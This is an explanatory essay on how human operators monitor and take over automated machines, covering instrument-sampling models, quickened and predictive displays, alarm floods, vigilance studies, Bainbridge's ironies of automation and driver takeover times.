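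They also suspected that their signals, made by adding many regular waves, were too predictable. When they substituted filtered electronic noise, the students found the task "much harder". The two students whose films they analysed looked at a 0.64 Hz dial 1.16 times per second, against a prediction of 1.28. A line through all six averages has a slope of about 1.5 looks per second for each hertz. An earlier study with four dials, in 1954, had given 2.4. Two looks per second for each hertz is therefore a fair planning figure for fast signals but too low for slow ones.

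In an accidental experiment, the student looked at the dead dial 20 times in the first minute, 12 times in the second and 9 in the third. By the tenth minute she had stopped looking at it and had divided those looks fairly evenly among the other five dials. This was sensible, but an operator who has learned that a reading never changes will be slow to notice when it does.

In another of the experiments, two dials showed signals with a correlation of 0.9, but observers spent only about 7% less time on the pair than they would have spent on two independent signals. Nobody had told them about the correlation, so pilots who understand how their instruments relate to each other may do better.

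### Looking for trouble

Supervisors seldom need to reconstruct a whole signal. Usually they want to know whether it's about to cross a limit, and then the time until the next look should depend on the last reading. Senders and colleagues derived a rule for this:

ρ(τ)·Y + n·σ·√(1 − ρ(τ)²) = L

Y is the last reading, measured from the signal's average, L is the limit, σ is the signal's standard deviation, and ρ(τ) is the correlation between readings τ seconds apart. The first term is the best guess of the value after τ seconds. The second is a margin for uncertainty, and n is larger for a more cautious operator. When their sum reaches L, it's time to look again.

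For example, suppose the limit is 1.6 standard deviations above the average, the caution factor n is 2, and the correlation fades as e^(−τ/60), with τ in seconds. If the last reading was average, the operator can wait 31 seconds before looking again. If it was one standard deviation above average, the wait falls to 3.4 seconds. Bandwidth is the same in both cases, so a fixed schedule would be too infrequent in one or needlessly frequent in the other.

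How often pilots look at an instrument also depends on what they need the reading for. Senders and colleagues cite early eye-movement studies in which pilots looked at each instrument more or less often depending on the manoeuvre and whether it was day or night. In 1968, Carbonell, Ward and Senders tested a more elaborate model on pilots in a flight simulator. In their model, pilots look next at the instrument that is riskiest to keep ignoring, and they reported good agreement with the pilots' recorded looks.

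In 2003, Christopher Wickens and colleagues published a larger test in *Attentional Models of Multitask Pilot Performance Using Advanced Display Technology*. Twelve instrument-rated pilots flew a simulator while watching for other traffic and handling messages from air traffic control. The model scored each area of the pilot's view by how often its information changed and how much it mattered to the pilot's tasks. It accounted for 94% of the variance in where the pilots looked, and for 90% in a second experiment. The fit is very close, though the areas were few and large and the researchers assigned the scores themselves. Bandwidth alone would not have predicted where the pilots looked as well, because pilots rarely look at a fast-changing display that doesn't matter to their tasks.

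### When the looks no longer fit

The share of time an operator spends reading a set of dials is the number of looks per second multiplied by the length of each look in seconds. For example, an operator might have three dials with a bandwidth of 0.05 Hz, two at 0.2 Hz and one at 0.5 Hz, and take 0.4 seconds for each look.

| Dials | Looks per second | Share of the operator's time |
|---|---|---|
| Three at 0.05 Hz | 0.3 | 12% |
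| Two at 0.2 Hz | 0.8 | 32% |
| One at 0.5 Hz | 1.0 | 40% |
| All six | 2.1 | 84% |
| All six and another at 0.5 Hz | 3.1 | 124% |

Adding the seventh dial makes the job impossible. The operator has to skip some looks, and the display gives no sign of which changes went unseen. Twenty more dials at 0.005 Hz would have added only 8%, so a count of the instruments on a panel reveals little about the work of watching it. (The students' results suggest that people would in fact look at the slow dials more often than that.)

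An operator who must spend 84% of the time looking at dials can still fall behind. Senders and colleagues pointed out that two dials may need a look at the same moment, and then one has to wait. If the needs arose at random times, the standard queueing formula would give an average wait of 0.84 × 0.4 / (2 × 0.16), or about 1.05 seconds, which is longer than the one second between the looks that the 0.5 Hz dial needs. An operator who plans ahead will wait less, since the needs don't arise entirely at random, but would still need a good deal of slack to keep up with the fastest dial. An operator who also has to talk, think or move the controls has even less time for looking. The same arithmetic applies on a larger scale when one person divides attention among several machines.

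### How quickly a reading goes out of date

A reading describes the machine as it was when the sensor took it. In an unstable system, any error in that reading keeps growing at the divergence rate, and new disturbances add to it. If the disturbances can push the system by at most M units per second, Khojasteh, Hedayatpour and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting timing information in event-triggered stabilization of linear systems with disturbances*, show that the error in a controller's estimate is at most

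e₀·e^(λT) + (M/λ)·(e^(λT) − 1)

where e₀ is the error at the start and T is the age of the reading in seconds. They derived this for the delay while a message is on its way, but the growth is the same if the reading is old because the operator was looking at something else.

How old a reading can be and still be useful therefore depends on the machine. If a process's error doubles every ten minutes, a minute-old reading is almost as good as a new one, because the starting error has grown by only 7%. For the plywood pendulum, the starting error doubles in a tenth of a second and grows by a factor of about 1,500 in a full second.

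Better sensors add little to the time a reading stays useful. Suppose the divergence rate is 0.35 per second (a doubling time of about 2 seconds), the operator can read the display to within 1 unit, disturbances move the machine by up to 0.2 units per second, and the operator has to know the machine's state to within 10 units. A reading then stays accurate enough for 5.4 seconds. A display ten times as precise extends this to 7.9 seconds, and a perfect one to 8.3. After 8.3 seconds, disturbances alone may have moved the machine more than 10 units from where the operator expects it to be, so the operator needs a new reading.

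The 5.4 seconds have to cover all the time from when the sensor takes a reading until the operator finishes using it. If the reading takes 2 seconds to reach the screen and the operator takes 1 second to respond, 2.4 seconds remain for looking elsewhere. Adding processing to make a display clearer may take more time than the clarity saves.

Going a long time between readings is less risky when a signal fluctuates around an average than when it diverges. The operator's uncertainty grows after each reading but levels off at the signal's ordinary spread, because eventually the operator knows only the average. An old reading is useless by then, but the process hasn't necessarily become dangerous.

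### Enough responses for the disturbances

Information doesn't help an operator who has too few ways to respond to it. W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), stated this as the law of requisite variety in his 1956 book *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. Variety here means the number of different states something can take.

Suppose a machine can suffer twelve different faults and the operator has three possible responses. Suppose also that for any one response, different faults lead to different outcomes. A given outcome can then come from at most one fault per response, so from at most three faults. Twelve faults must therefore produce at least four outcomes, however well the operator chooses. In general:

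number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

This operator would need twelve responses to get the same good outcome every time. Ashby also noted that a regulator can't regulate more than its capacity as a communication channel allows. An operator who has time to take in only 3 bits before acting can choose among at most eight responses, even if the console has a thousand buttons.

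The law is a counting argument, and it requires a separate response for each fault only if no single response leads to the same outcome for several of them. When stopping is safe, for example, the operator can press a shutdown button without knowing which of the twelve faults has occurred. Engineers can also reduce the variety that reaches the operator, for instance with thick insulation that evens out the temperature before anyone has to correct it.

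### Does a good regulator need a model?

In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Its theorem is about a table, though people often cite it as proof that an operator needs a mental model of the machine. Each row of the table is a state of the system, each column is a response by the regulator, and each cell is the outcome of that pair. The regulator sees the state and picks a response, perhaps at random. Conant and Ashby call a regulator good if it makes the outcomes as predictable as possible, meaning that it minimizes their entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify the outcome.

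The proof first shows that the best regulator's responses to any given state all lead to the same outcome. If some led to outcome A and others to outcome B, the regulator could make outcomes more predictable by always choosing the response whose outcome is already more common overall. When several responses lead to the same outcome, the regulator can settle on one of them, so the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same state. Its responses are therefore a function of the system's states, which is what Conant and Ashby mean by a model.

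The theorem shows much less than its title suggests. John Wentworth, who reworked it in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* in 2021, objected that a function from states to responses isn't what people normally mean by a model. A lookup table would qualify, and so would a regulator that gives the same response in every state, if that response happened to produce the same outcome each time. The regulator doesn't have to represent how the system works or what it will do next. The outcomes also only have to be predictable, not desirable, so a regulator that always wrecks the machine in the same way would get a perfect score.

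Conant and Ashby also let the regulator see the system's state directly, which removes the main reason for having a model. In Wentworth's version, the regulator receives only partial information, has to store a summary of it, and learns only later which of many possible goals to pursue. If the goals are varied enough, the summary must contain everything the information revealed about the system's state, or the regulator will do worse on some of them. This is closer to the position of a supervisor who watches for an hour without knowing which fault, if any, will occur.

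The evidence for models is firmer in control systems. The pendulum's controller ran the pendulum's equations between messages to estimate where the pendulum was. An operator who looks away from a dial for ten seconds has to make a similar estimate, and will misjudge the machine's state if their idea of the machine is wrong, even if every reading was correct. With a good model, the operator needs new information only about what the model can't predict, as in Lam and Zénon's tracking task.

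Sometimes a very small model is enough. In 1976, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved what is now called the internal model principle. It says that a controller must contain a copy of the process generating a disturbance if it is to cancel that disturbance completely, and keep doing so when the machine's characteristics change slightly. The cruise control in the first section let the car slow by 0.05 miles per hour on a steady hill because it responded only to the present error. Engineers remove this remaining error by making the controller also respond to the running total of past errors. The total stops changing only when the error is zero, and it then supplies the constant extra throttle that a constant slope requires. The controller has no map of the road or model of the engine, and the car would drop below its set speed again on a hill that keeps getting steeper.

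## Why does showing the operator more sensor data give limited gains?

An operator who has every sensor reading still has to work out what correction to make. Suppose a cart rolls freely along a track, and the operator controls only how hard a motor pushes it. The cart's distance from a mark doesn't show whether to push or brake, because that also depends on its speed. To estimate the speed from a distance display, the operator has to compare two readings. If each reading is accurate to half a metre, the estimate can be wrong by one metre per second when the readings are a second apart, and by two when they are half a second apart. Waiting longer between readings reduces this error, but the cart's speed may have changed by then.

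This work helps explain why effective delays were longer when operators had to respond to an error's rate of change. Responding to acceleration is even harder. In *Evaluation of a Display with Both Quickened and Status Information*, Neal (1996) notes that the eye perceives acceleration poorly and the brain can't easily compute it.

### Reducing the operator to an amplifier

In *A Design Philosophy for Man-Machine Control Systems*, Birmingham and Taylor (1954) of the US Naval Research Laboratory proposed giving this work to the machine. They had evidence that people respond more precisely and consistently on simpler tasks, at least for short periods. They concluded that a system performs best when the person "need act only as a simple amplifier", which means only moving the control in proportion to what the display shows.

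They described two ways to arrange this. Unburdening relieves the operator of adding up over time. For example, a gunner whose handle sets the gun's position has to keep turning the handle to follow a target moving at a steady speed. If the handle sets the gun's speed instead, the machine does the adding up and the gunner can hold the handle still. Quickening relieves the operator of working out rates of change by immediately showing the effects of the operator's actions.

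For the cart, a quickened display combines position and speed into one signal:

q = x + a·v

Here x is the distance from the mark, v is the speed (negative when the cart is moving towards the mark), and a is a number of seconds that the designer chooses. If nobody pushes the cart, q is where it will be after a seconds. The operator acts as an amplifier and pushes against whatever q shows, so the acceleration is −K·q. The cart's motion then follows

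acceleration + K·a·v + K·x = 0

The middle term opposes the motion, like friction, and brings the cart to rest. Without quickening, a is zero and that term disappears. A cart that starts 10 metres away, with K equal to 0.25, would then cross the mark at 5 metres per second and swing back and forth indefinitely. Any delay by the operator would make the swings grow.

When *a* is set to 4 seconds, the same operator brings the cart smoothly to the mark with the same simple response. These figures leave out the operator's delay, which is short compared with the cart's slow motion.

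| Time | Distance from mark | Speed towards mark | Quickened signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10.0 m | 0 | 10.0 |
| 2 s | 7.4 m | 1.8 m/s | 0 |
| 4 s | 4.1 m | 1.4 m/s | −1.4 |
| 6 s | 2.0 m | 0.7 m/s | −1.0 |
| 8 s | 0.9 m | 0.4 m/s | −0.5 |

The signal changes sign after two seconds, so the operator starts to brake while the cart is still more than 7 metres from the mark. Someone watching only the distance would have to judge from experience when to brake.

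### Experiments with quickened displays

In a conference volume from NASA (1967), F. A. Muckler and R. W. Obermayer describe a test that held the data constant and changed only whether the operator or the display combined it. Twelve students corrected a drifting error with a stick that controlled acceleration. Six saw the error and its rate of change as two separate bars, and the other six saw the sum of the two as a single bar. The average squared error was 3.03 with the separate bars and 1.15 with the single bar, so the typical error was about 40% smaller with the single bar. The group with the single bar also moved the stick less. Muckler and Obermayer acknowledged that some of the difference may come from the students themselves, because each display was tested on a different group.

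Verdi, Ornstein and colleagues (1965), in *Effects of Display Quickening on Human Transfer Functions*, found that quickening can increase the true error between the target and the machine's actual position. Ten employees of an aircraft company practised with several levels of quickening, for 100 one-minute trials at each level, and then did ten more trials with three of the displays in a balanced order. On these final trials, full quickening cut the error on the display from 0.19 to 0.06, on a relative scale, but the true error rose from 0.19 to 0.35.

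The operators followed the display well, but it led them to the wrong position. Its signal added the machine's speed and acceleration to the machine's position but ignored the target's speed and acceleration. Suppose a target moves at one unit per second and the display adds the distance the machine would travel in half a second. When the machine matches the target's speed, the display reads zero if the machine is half a unit behind, so an operator who keeps it at zero will stay half a unit behind. Birmingham and Taylor had specified an extra circuit to remove this bias for any target motion other than jumps between fixed positions. Verdi and colleagues left it out, and they point out that most earlier studies of quickening had scored only the error on the display, which can't reveal the problem.

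The students' single bar used the rate of change of the error, which includes the target's motion, so it had no such bias. This probably explains most of the disagreement between the two experiments.

A quickened display also hides the machine's true state. In Neal's example, a pilot has to avoid a mountain. The marker moves to the desired position soon after the pilot moves the stick, but a large aircraft takes several seconds to follow, so the pilot may think for an instant that the correction was large enough. Neal tested three displays on 18 participants, who controlled a machine whose stick set its acceleration. One display showed the machine's true position, one showed the quickened signal, and one showed both. After two minutes of tracking, the quickened and combined displays gave the best results. After ten minutes, the combined display was best and the quickened display was worst.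 With practice, participants had evidently learned to do much of what the quickening did.

Garg and Schmidt (1988), in *Experimental investigation of control/display augmentation effects in a compensatory tracking task*, also found "only limited improvement" in true tracking from changes to the display alone. Very strong quickening made tracking worse. Adding the true state to the display helped at moderate levels of quickening but not at very high ones, where the two signals conflicted.

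### Displays that predict

A predictive display shows the machine's actual state and an estimate of where it is going. The computer makes this estimate by running a model of the machine faster than real time, using an assumption about what the operator will do next.

In *Pilot Performance During a Simulated Standard Instrument Procedure Turn* (Kreifeldt and Wempe, 1973), airline pilots flew a simulated light aircraft through a standard course reversal in a steady crosswind. In half the trials, the map included a line showing the path the aircraft would follow over the next 30 seconds if the pilot returned the stick to neutral. The computer redrew the line 20 times a second. The table gives typical errors for five pilots. The experimenters excluded a sixth, who had made several extremely large errors without the line.

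| Crosswind, as a share of airspeed | Sideways error without line | Sideways error with line | Altitude error without line | Altitude error with line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 286 ft | 149 ft | 18 ft | 14 ft |
| 10% | 301 ft | 150 ft | 23 ft | 15 ft |
| 20% | 343 ft | 143 ft | 29 ft | 14 ft |

The line roughly halved the sideways error, and the wind no longer affected it. The pilots also held altitude better, clearly so in the strongest wind, although the line didn't show altitude. Kreifeldt and Wempe attribute this to the pilots needing to give the map less attention and making gentler turns, which disturbed the altitude less. The display helped a lot, but the computer had the exact wind and the aircraft's equations, so it could calculate what the pilots could otherwise only estimate.

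In another experiment in the NASA volume, Syozo Yasui and Laurence Young showed operators a spot on a screen whose coordinates were the errors in position and speed. When a computer added a line marking where to reverse the control, the operators settled the machine in less than half the time. They could see both errors with or without the line, so the improvement came from showing them when to act.

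### Adding another channel

Adding instruments, or sending the same information by sound as well as sight, doesn't raise the operator's throughput much, since each new instrument that needs a separate look takes time from the others. Moving the symbols onto one screen doesn't eliminate the time spent looking between them. In Clement, Allen and Graham (1971), *Pilot Experiments for a Theory of Integrated Display Format*, two pilots with such a screen still looked back and forth between the symbols, spending 0.4 to 0.5 seconds on each.

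People can use some information without looking straight at it. In the same experiments, pilots tracked a line or dial about as well when it was 10 degrees away from where they were looking as when it was directly in front of them, but they did worse at 20 degrees.

The better reason to add a second channel is that operators miss signals. A tone can reach someone who is looking away from a warning light. If an operator misses one light in ten and one tone in ten, and the misses are unrelated, the operator will miss only one in a hundred faults that set off both. The real figure would be higher, because someone absorbed in another problem may miss both. The tone also doesn't help the operator diagnose the fault, which often takes longer than noticing it.

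Adding warnings can also make each one harder to notice. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Information Processing and Design* (2011) explains that a single value in a different colour stands out at once, but no colour stands out on a screen that has many. It advises using no more than four or five colours or pitches as codes, because people make errors when they have to identify more than that.

### The delay that remains

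Even a perfect display cannot eliminate the operator's own delay. At best, quickening lets the operator treat an acceleration-controlled machine as rate-controlled, which would cut the average delay in the tracking experiments from 0.33 to 0.18 seconds. With the usual 45-degree phase margin, the highest crossover frequency then rises from 2.4 to about 4.4 radians per second. This improvement is worthwhile, but further signal processing cannot shorten the time that the eye, nerves and muscles take. An automatic controller with a total delay of 0.03 seconds could reach 26 radians per second with the same phase margin.

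The computer that draws the quickened display has already done most of the controller's work. For the cart, it has measured the position and speed and combined them in the right proportion, so it only has to multiply the result by −0.25 and send it to the motor. If a motor can take the command, the computer could usually send it directly, without the operator's delay.

Charles Kelley, a psychologist who worked on predictive displays, described such a controller in the NASA volume. It predicted a simulated submarine's error a fixed time ahead, assuming no correction, then reversed the sign and sent the result to the controls as a command. With a suitable prediction time and strength of response, the submarine dived stably. A display could instead have shown the same predicted error to a person, who would then correct it.

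Aircraft already let either the pilot or the autopilot follow computed steering commands. A flight director calculates the pitch and roll needed to follow a chosen path and displays them as bars, which the pilot can match by hand. An autopilot "simply follows the cues" from the flight director, according to *Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. The chapter says that following the bars by hand greatly increases pilots' workload, because they have to program the flight director as well as fly, and that in many cases they would have less to do with it off. A US Army manual, *TM 1-1510-218-10*, describes the same shared commands and says that pilots can use the display to monitor the autopilot when it is following them.

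When hardware was much less capable than it is now, Dooley (1962) wrote in *Transfer of Training Between Tracking Tasks Employing Quickened and Unquickened Displays* that engineers could usually design a machine to take over the operator's part in any specific tracking task. He favored keeping the person because automatic systems were expensive, mostly suited to a single application, and less flexible than people. Computers have since become cheap, so expense is now a much weaker reason, but flexibility still matters.

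People seem to add little to the tracking itself. Muckler and Obermayer fitted a formula to their students' stick movements using only the error and its rate of change, and it accounted for about 46% of the variance. The rest includes random movement and whatever the simple formula missed, and nothing in the results suggests that this remaining variation made the tracking more accurate.

### What the person still adds

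The risk of a faulty sensor is not in itself a good reason to keep a person at the controls, because an operator with a second source of information can notice the fault just as well while the computer steers. If the cart's speed sensor sticks at zero, the quickened signal becomes the plain distance, and an automatic controller will send the cart back and forth past the mark. An operator who sees only the quickened signal will do the same, but one who can also see the cart will soon notice that something is wrong. The FAA similarly tells pilots never to assume that the flight director is right and to compare it with the other instruments.

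The person is also the one who knows what the machine is for. Kelley asked readers to imagine someone driving the same car over the same route for different purposes: to get a woman in labour to hospital, to save petrol when the tank is nearly empty, to show a visitor the sights, or to reach a garage with bad brakes. The driver should drive differently each time, and can work out how without a new program. An autopilot has only the goals someone has entered. According to the FAA, an autopilot in heading mode will hold the selected heading until the fuel runs out. It will also fly the aircraft into a stall if the pilot selects a climb too steep for the engines. In both cases the pilot has to change the goal, but doesn't need to move the control surfaces by hand.

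Unforeseen events are harder to deal with this way. Kelley distinguished changes that an operator observes directly from those the operator has to infer. A driver who sees ice ahead can slow down before reaching it, and may notice it even if the car has no sensor for it. A driver whose brakes have just got wet finds out only when the car responds differently than he expected. Drivers therefore try the brakes after a deep puddle, and pilots sometimes move the stick slightly to check that the aircraft responds. People get this kind of evidence all the time when they are steering, but not when they are watching an autopilot. This is probably the best argument for leaving a person in direct control, though Kelley noted that automatic systems can use test signals too.

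Even then, diagnosis can be difficult. Kelley observed that an operator who sees a surprising response learns that his idea of the machine is wrong, but not how it is wrong. A quickened signal doesn't help, because it combines readings that might reveal the cause if he saw them separately.

### Alarm floods

Control rooms have the opposite problem because they usually show the operator all the separate readings. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. A light went out when the control system commanded the valve to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators cut back their flow because another instrument seemed to show too much water. Nobody shut off the leak for more than two hours, and about half of the reactor core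 melted.

The presidential commission that investigated the accident reported that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and that the control room had no system for suppressing the unimportant ones. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, about forty to fifty displays showed something abnormal, and the operators had to combine them to find out what was wrong. The readings did contain clues. For example, the pipe below the relief valve was hot, but the valve had been leaking for weeks and the operators were used to a high temperature there.

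A single fault can set off dozens of alarms as its effects spread. Most of these alarms add little information about the cause, because they follow from one another, but the operator still has to spend time on each. The alarm rate is also highest when the operator most needs time to think.

Industry guidelines now set limits on how often alarms should occur. Under EEMUA 191, from a British association of equipment users, an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation is very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable. Up to ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset should be manageable. The American standard ISA-18.2 has similar figures for each operator and defines more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood. These limits are based more on industrial experience than on controlled experiments, and in practice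 they vary with how much work each alarm requires.

In the last 11 minutes before a 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators received 275 alarms, according to the British safety regulator. That is about 125 per operator in ten minutes, more than twelve times the rate that counts as an alarm flood. As at Three Mile Island, a valve was not in the position shown on the control room display. Suppressing the repeated alarms would have given the operators more time, but it wouldn't have corrected the display.

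### Showing how the process works

Combining sensor readings into a picture leaves operators with fewer separate readings to check. The ILO Encyclopaedia describes a display proposed for nuclear control rooms in which each measurement is a spoke of a wheel. When everything is normal, the ends of the spokes form a regular polygon, and different problems distort it in different ways. Operators can notice a distorted shape quickly, but they find it harder to read the individual values. The shape may also have no connection with how the plant works, so an operator who notices a distortion may still not know what it means.

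Ecological interface design, which the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen and the Canadian engineer Kim Vicente developed from the late 1980s, deals with this second problem. Its displays show the constraints the process must obey, such as the conservation of mass and energy, alongside the state of the equipment. This approach is the strongest objection to the argument that better displays bring limited gains, because it is meant to help operators find out what has gone wrong, the task that a quickened display supports least.

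A tank that receives 10 litres of water a second and releases 8 should gain 2 litres a second. An ecological display might draw the two flows as bars, one above the other, and join their ends with a line whose slope shows how fast the level should be rising. If the tank is instead losing 1 litre a second, the slope won't match the change in level. Three litres a second are missing, so either the tank is leaking or a sensor is wrong. The designer didn't have to foresee the particular leak, because any leak causes the same kind of mismatch. Separate displays of the two flows and the level contain the same numbers, but the operator would have to think of doing the subtraction.

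In 1996, Pawlak and Vicente reported an experiment with a simulated plant that heated water in two tanks. Some people used an ecological display and others used one that showed only the physical equipment, and both groups practised for about a month. The groups did equally well when the plant ran normally. When the experimenters introduced faults, people with the ecological display detected them faster and diagnosed them more accurately. These results fit the idea that the ecological display helps people reason about the process but does little for routine control.

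The advantage depends on having the right sensors. To check the balance in the tank, the computer needs a level gauge and a flow meter on each pipe, but plants often lack some of the instruments the display needs. Reising and Sanderson found in 2004 that an ecological display may lose its advantage in diagnosing failures when a plant has minimal instruments. If the computer fills in a missing flow by assuming that the tank doesn't leak, the display will always show a balance, so the operator can't see a leak.

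## How long does a supervisor need to notice a failure and take over?

The people in the tracking experiments were already watching the line with a hand on the stick, and they responded within a few tenths of a second. A supervisor may be looking at something else when a fault starts, and may not have touched the controls for hours. Responding then takes seconds, or minutes if the fault is hard to diagnose.

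### The time budget

The time budget is the time from the start of a fault until nobody can prevent the harm any longer. In that time the operator has to detect the fault, understand it, decide what to do and act, and the machine has to respond to the action:

detect + understand + decide + act + wait for the effect < time budget

For an unstable machine, the budget depends on the doubling time. If a fault begins as an error of size e₀ and does harm at size L, then

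time budget = doubling time × log₂(L / e₀)

An error that starts at 1% of the harmful size must double about 6.6 times to become harmful. If it doubles every 10 minutes, the operator has over an hour to notice it and take over. If it doubles every 2 seconds, the operator has 13 seconds. At the X-29's doubling time of 0.12 seconds, the operator has less than one second.

Detection can use up much of the available time before anyone starts deciding what to do. An alarm set at 10% of the harmful size goes off after 3.3 doublings, when half the time has gone. An alarm set at 5% goes off one doubling time earlier, but ordinary fluctuations will trigger it more often.

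### Watching for something that rarely happens

During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed echoes towards the end of a long watch. In his clock test, volunteers watched a pointer move in steps around a blank dial and responded when it jumped twice the usual distance. The double jumps were rare and came at irregular times. Anyone paying attention could see them, but the volunteers missed more as the session went on, and much of the increase came in the first half-hour.

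Bainbridge concluded from such studies that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. This is somewhat stronger than the clock test supports, because Mackworth's volunteers got worse but still caught most of the jumps. That detection rate would still be too low for faults that can destroy a plant.

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested people who, unlike Mackworth's volunteers, had other work to do. They steered and managed fuel by hand in a simple flight simulation while an automatic system handled engine faults. The system sometimes missed a fault, and the volunteers were supposed to catch it. They missed far more of these failures when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. They monitored the engine well when that was their only task.

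Psychologists call this complacency, but it seems to be a sensible use of attention rather than laziness, as it was for the student who stopped looking at a dead dial. People who have three tasks and a machine that reliably handles one of them will watch the other two. The more reliable the machine is, the more reason its operator has to look elsewhere, and the more likely the operator is to miss one of its rare failures.

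### Controlling compared with watching

Around 1980, Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel compared people steering a simulated machine with people watching an autopilot steer it. Both groups had to respond when the machine's behaviour suddenly changed, and those steering noticed sooner. This supports Kelley's point about the evidence people get from steering.

Fully automating one task can also slow an operator's responses on another. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, put twelve professional pilots in a simulator where they steered, watched lights and gauges, and attacked ground targets. Under full automation, the computer found the targets and fired at them, while under partial automation the pilot did the firing. The pilots responded faster to abnormal lights and gauges under partial automation, although Hancock had predicted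 that they would do best on the other tasks under full automation, which left them the least to do.

The automated trials lasted only six minutes, so Mackworth's slow decline can't explain this. The pilots may have been busy counting, because Hancock told them that after the fully automated trial he would ask how many targets the computer had correctly destroyed. The result still has some use, since checking a computer's work also takes attention. Bainbridge mentions an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

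In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had volunteers solve navigation problems with a computer adviser that had varying degrees of control over the decision, then continue without it after it failed. Lower awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and volunteers who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought this loss, known as the out-of-the-loop problem, occurred mainly because the volunteers shifted from active to passive thinking. The volunteers already had the data, so a better view of it would not have solved the problem.

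A supervisor can stay involved without doing all the work by hand. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, had thirty students clear moving targets from a screen at ten levels of automation. The students cleared the most targets when they chose what to do and the computer helped carry it out. They cleared fewer when the computer also helped devise the strategy, and let the most targets expire when they did everything manually.

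### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* predates most of these experiments. Its argument begins with the tasks designers leave to the operator, mostly monitoring the automation and taking over if it fails.

People are bad at watching for rare events, so an automatic alarm has to do it for them. Somebody must then notice when the alarm fails, and the operator will be no better at watching for that. The operator also cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because companies install computers to decide faster and weigh more variables than a person can. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

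Taking over calls for manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has spent a long time only monitoring may now perform like an inexperienced one. The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. In plants under manual control, operators would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

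People take over when something is wrong and the process needs unusual actions, so the operator should be more skilled and less busy than average. This leads to Bainbridge's last irony, that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

The experiments support the steps about monitoring and awareness reasonably well. Her article gives less evidence for the step about manual skill. It cites comparisons of experienced and inexperienced operators, but no measurements of the same operators before and after a period of monitoring. She advised letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or giving them a simulator.

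She also warned that automatic control can hide a fault by correcting for it. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot corrected for a failing engine, so the pilot didn't notice the problem until the autopilot could no longer compensate. The aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. The autopilot had used up most of the time budget before detection could begin.

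### The reply that people also rescue systems

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, accept Bainbridge's ironies but object to how engineers have responded to such problems. Engineers tend to treat variation in human performance as a defect and try to remove it with training, procedures and more automation. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that systems work largely because people vary what they do. Designers can't foresee every condition, so people have to adjust when the work differs from what the designers imagined.

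One of Hollnagel and Dekker's examples comes from a 1996 study of heart surgery by Richard Cook and David Woods. A new monitoring system didn't show anaesthetists rapid changes in blood pressure in a usable form. The staff developed a long set-up routine to relabel and rearrange the channels before every operation, and came to call the result the "normal" screen. Hollnagel and Dekker add that in unusual situations, breaking a procedure can be safer than following it.

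This is a good objection to designs that limit the operator to a fixed menu of responses, but a weaker argument for relying on an operator to take over quickly. Hollnagel and Dekker give cases of people making up for bad design, but they don't count these rescues and compare them with the number of errors. The anaesthetic teams improvised before the operation, when they had time to try things out. When people have only a few seconds to respond, variation between them mainly means that some respond too late.

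### How long drivers take

The most data on this variation comes from cars, because thousands of volunteers have waited in driving simulators for the car to hand back control. The driver of a partially automated car (Level 2 on the industry's scale) has to watch the road throughout, while the driver of a conditionally automated car (Level 3) may do something else until the car issues a takeover request.

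Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They measured from the request, or from the event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the means for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Experiments that compared two conditions directly show where some of that range comes from:

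| Condition | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with alert | +1.19 s |
| Hands-free visual task | +0.29 s |
| Long time budget, compared with short | +1.35 s |
| Other traffic around | +0.49 s |
| Sound added to a visual request | −1.41 s |
| Second takeover, compared with first | −1.00 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound come from five or fewer studies each. (Driving researchers count the time budget until the car would reach the hazard at its present speed, so their budgets also have to cover the braking.)

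Drivers sometimes take longer to take over than they need to. The mean of nearly 20 seconds came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, and drivers with time to spare check their mirrors, put things down and adjust their seat. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish drivers' ability to respond from their motivation to, and they don't recommend a short takeover time as a design target. Urgent conditions are a better guide to what people can do under pressure. Takeover times averaged 2.25 seconds when drivers had eight seconds or less before a collision or were told to respond as fast as possible.

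### The slow responders

As Zhang and colleagues point out, crashes depend on the slowest responses, not on the mean. Response times have a long tail because they can't be less than zero but can be very long. In the meta-analysis, conditions with a longer mean response time also had a wider spread (correlation 0.82).

A rough calculation shows how much longer than average the slowest drivers may take. If the mean takeover time is 2.7 seconds, the standard deviation is half that, and the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, one driver in twenty takes longer than 5.3 seconds, one in a hundred longer than 7.2, and one in a thousand longer than 10.4. The standard deviation and the shape of the distribution are assumptions, and the calculation leaves out drivers who have fallen asleep.

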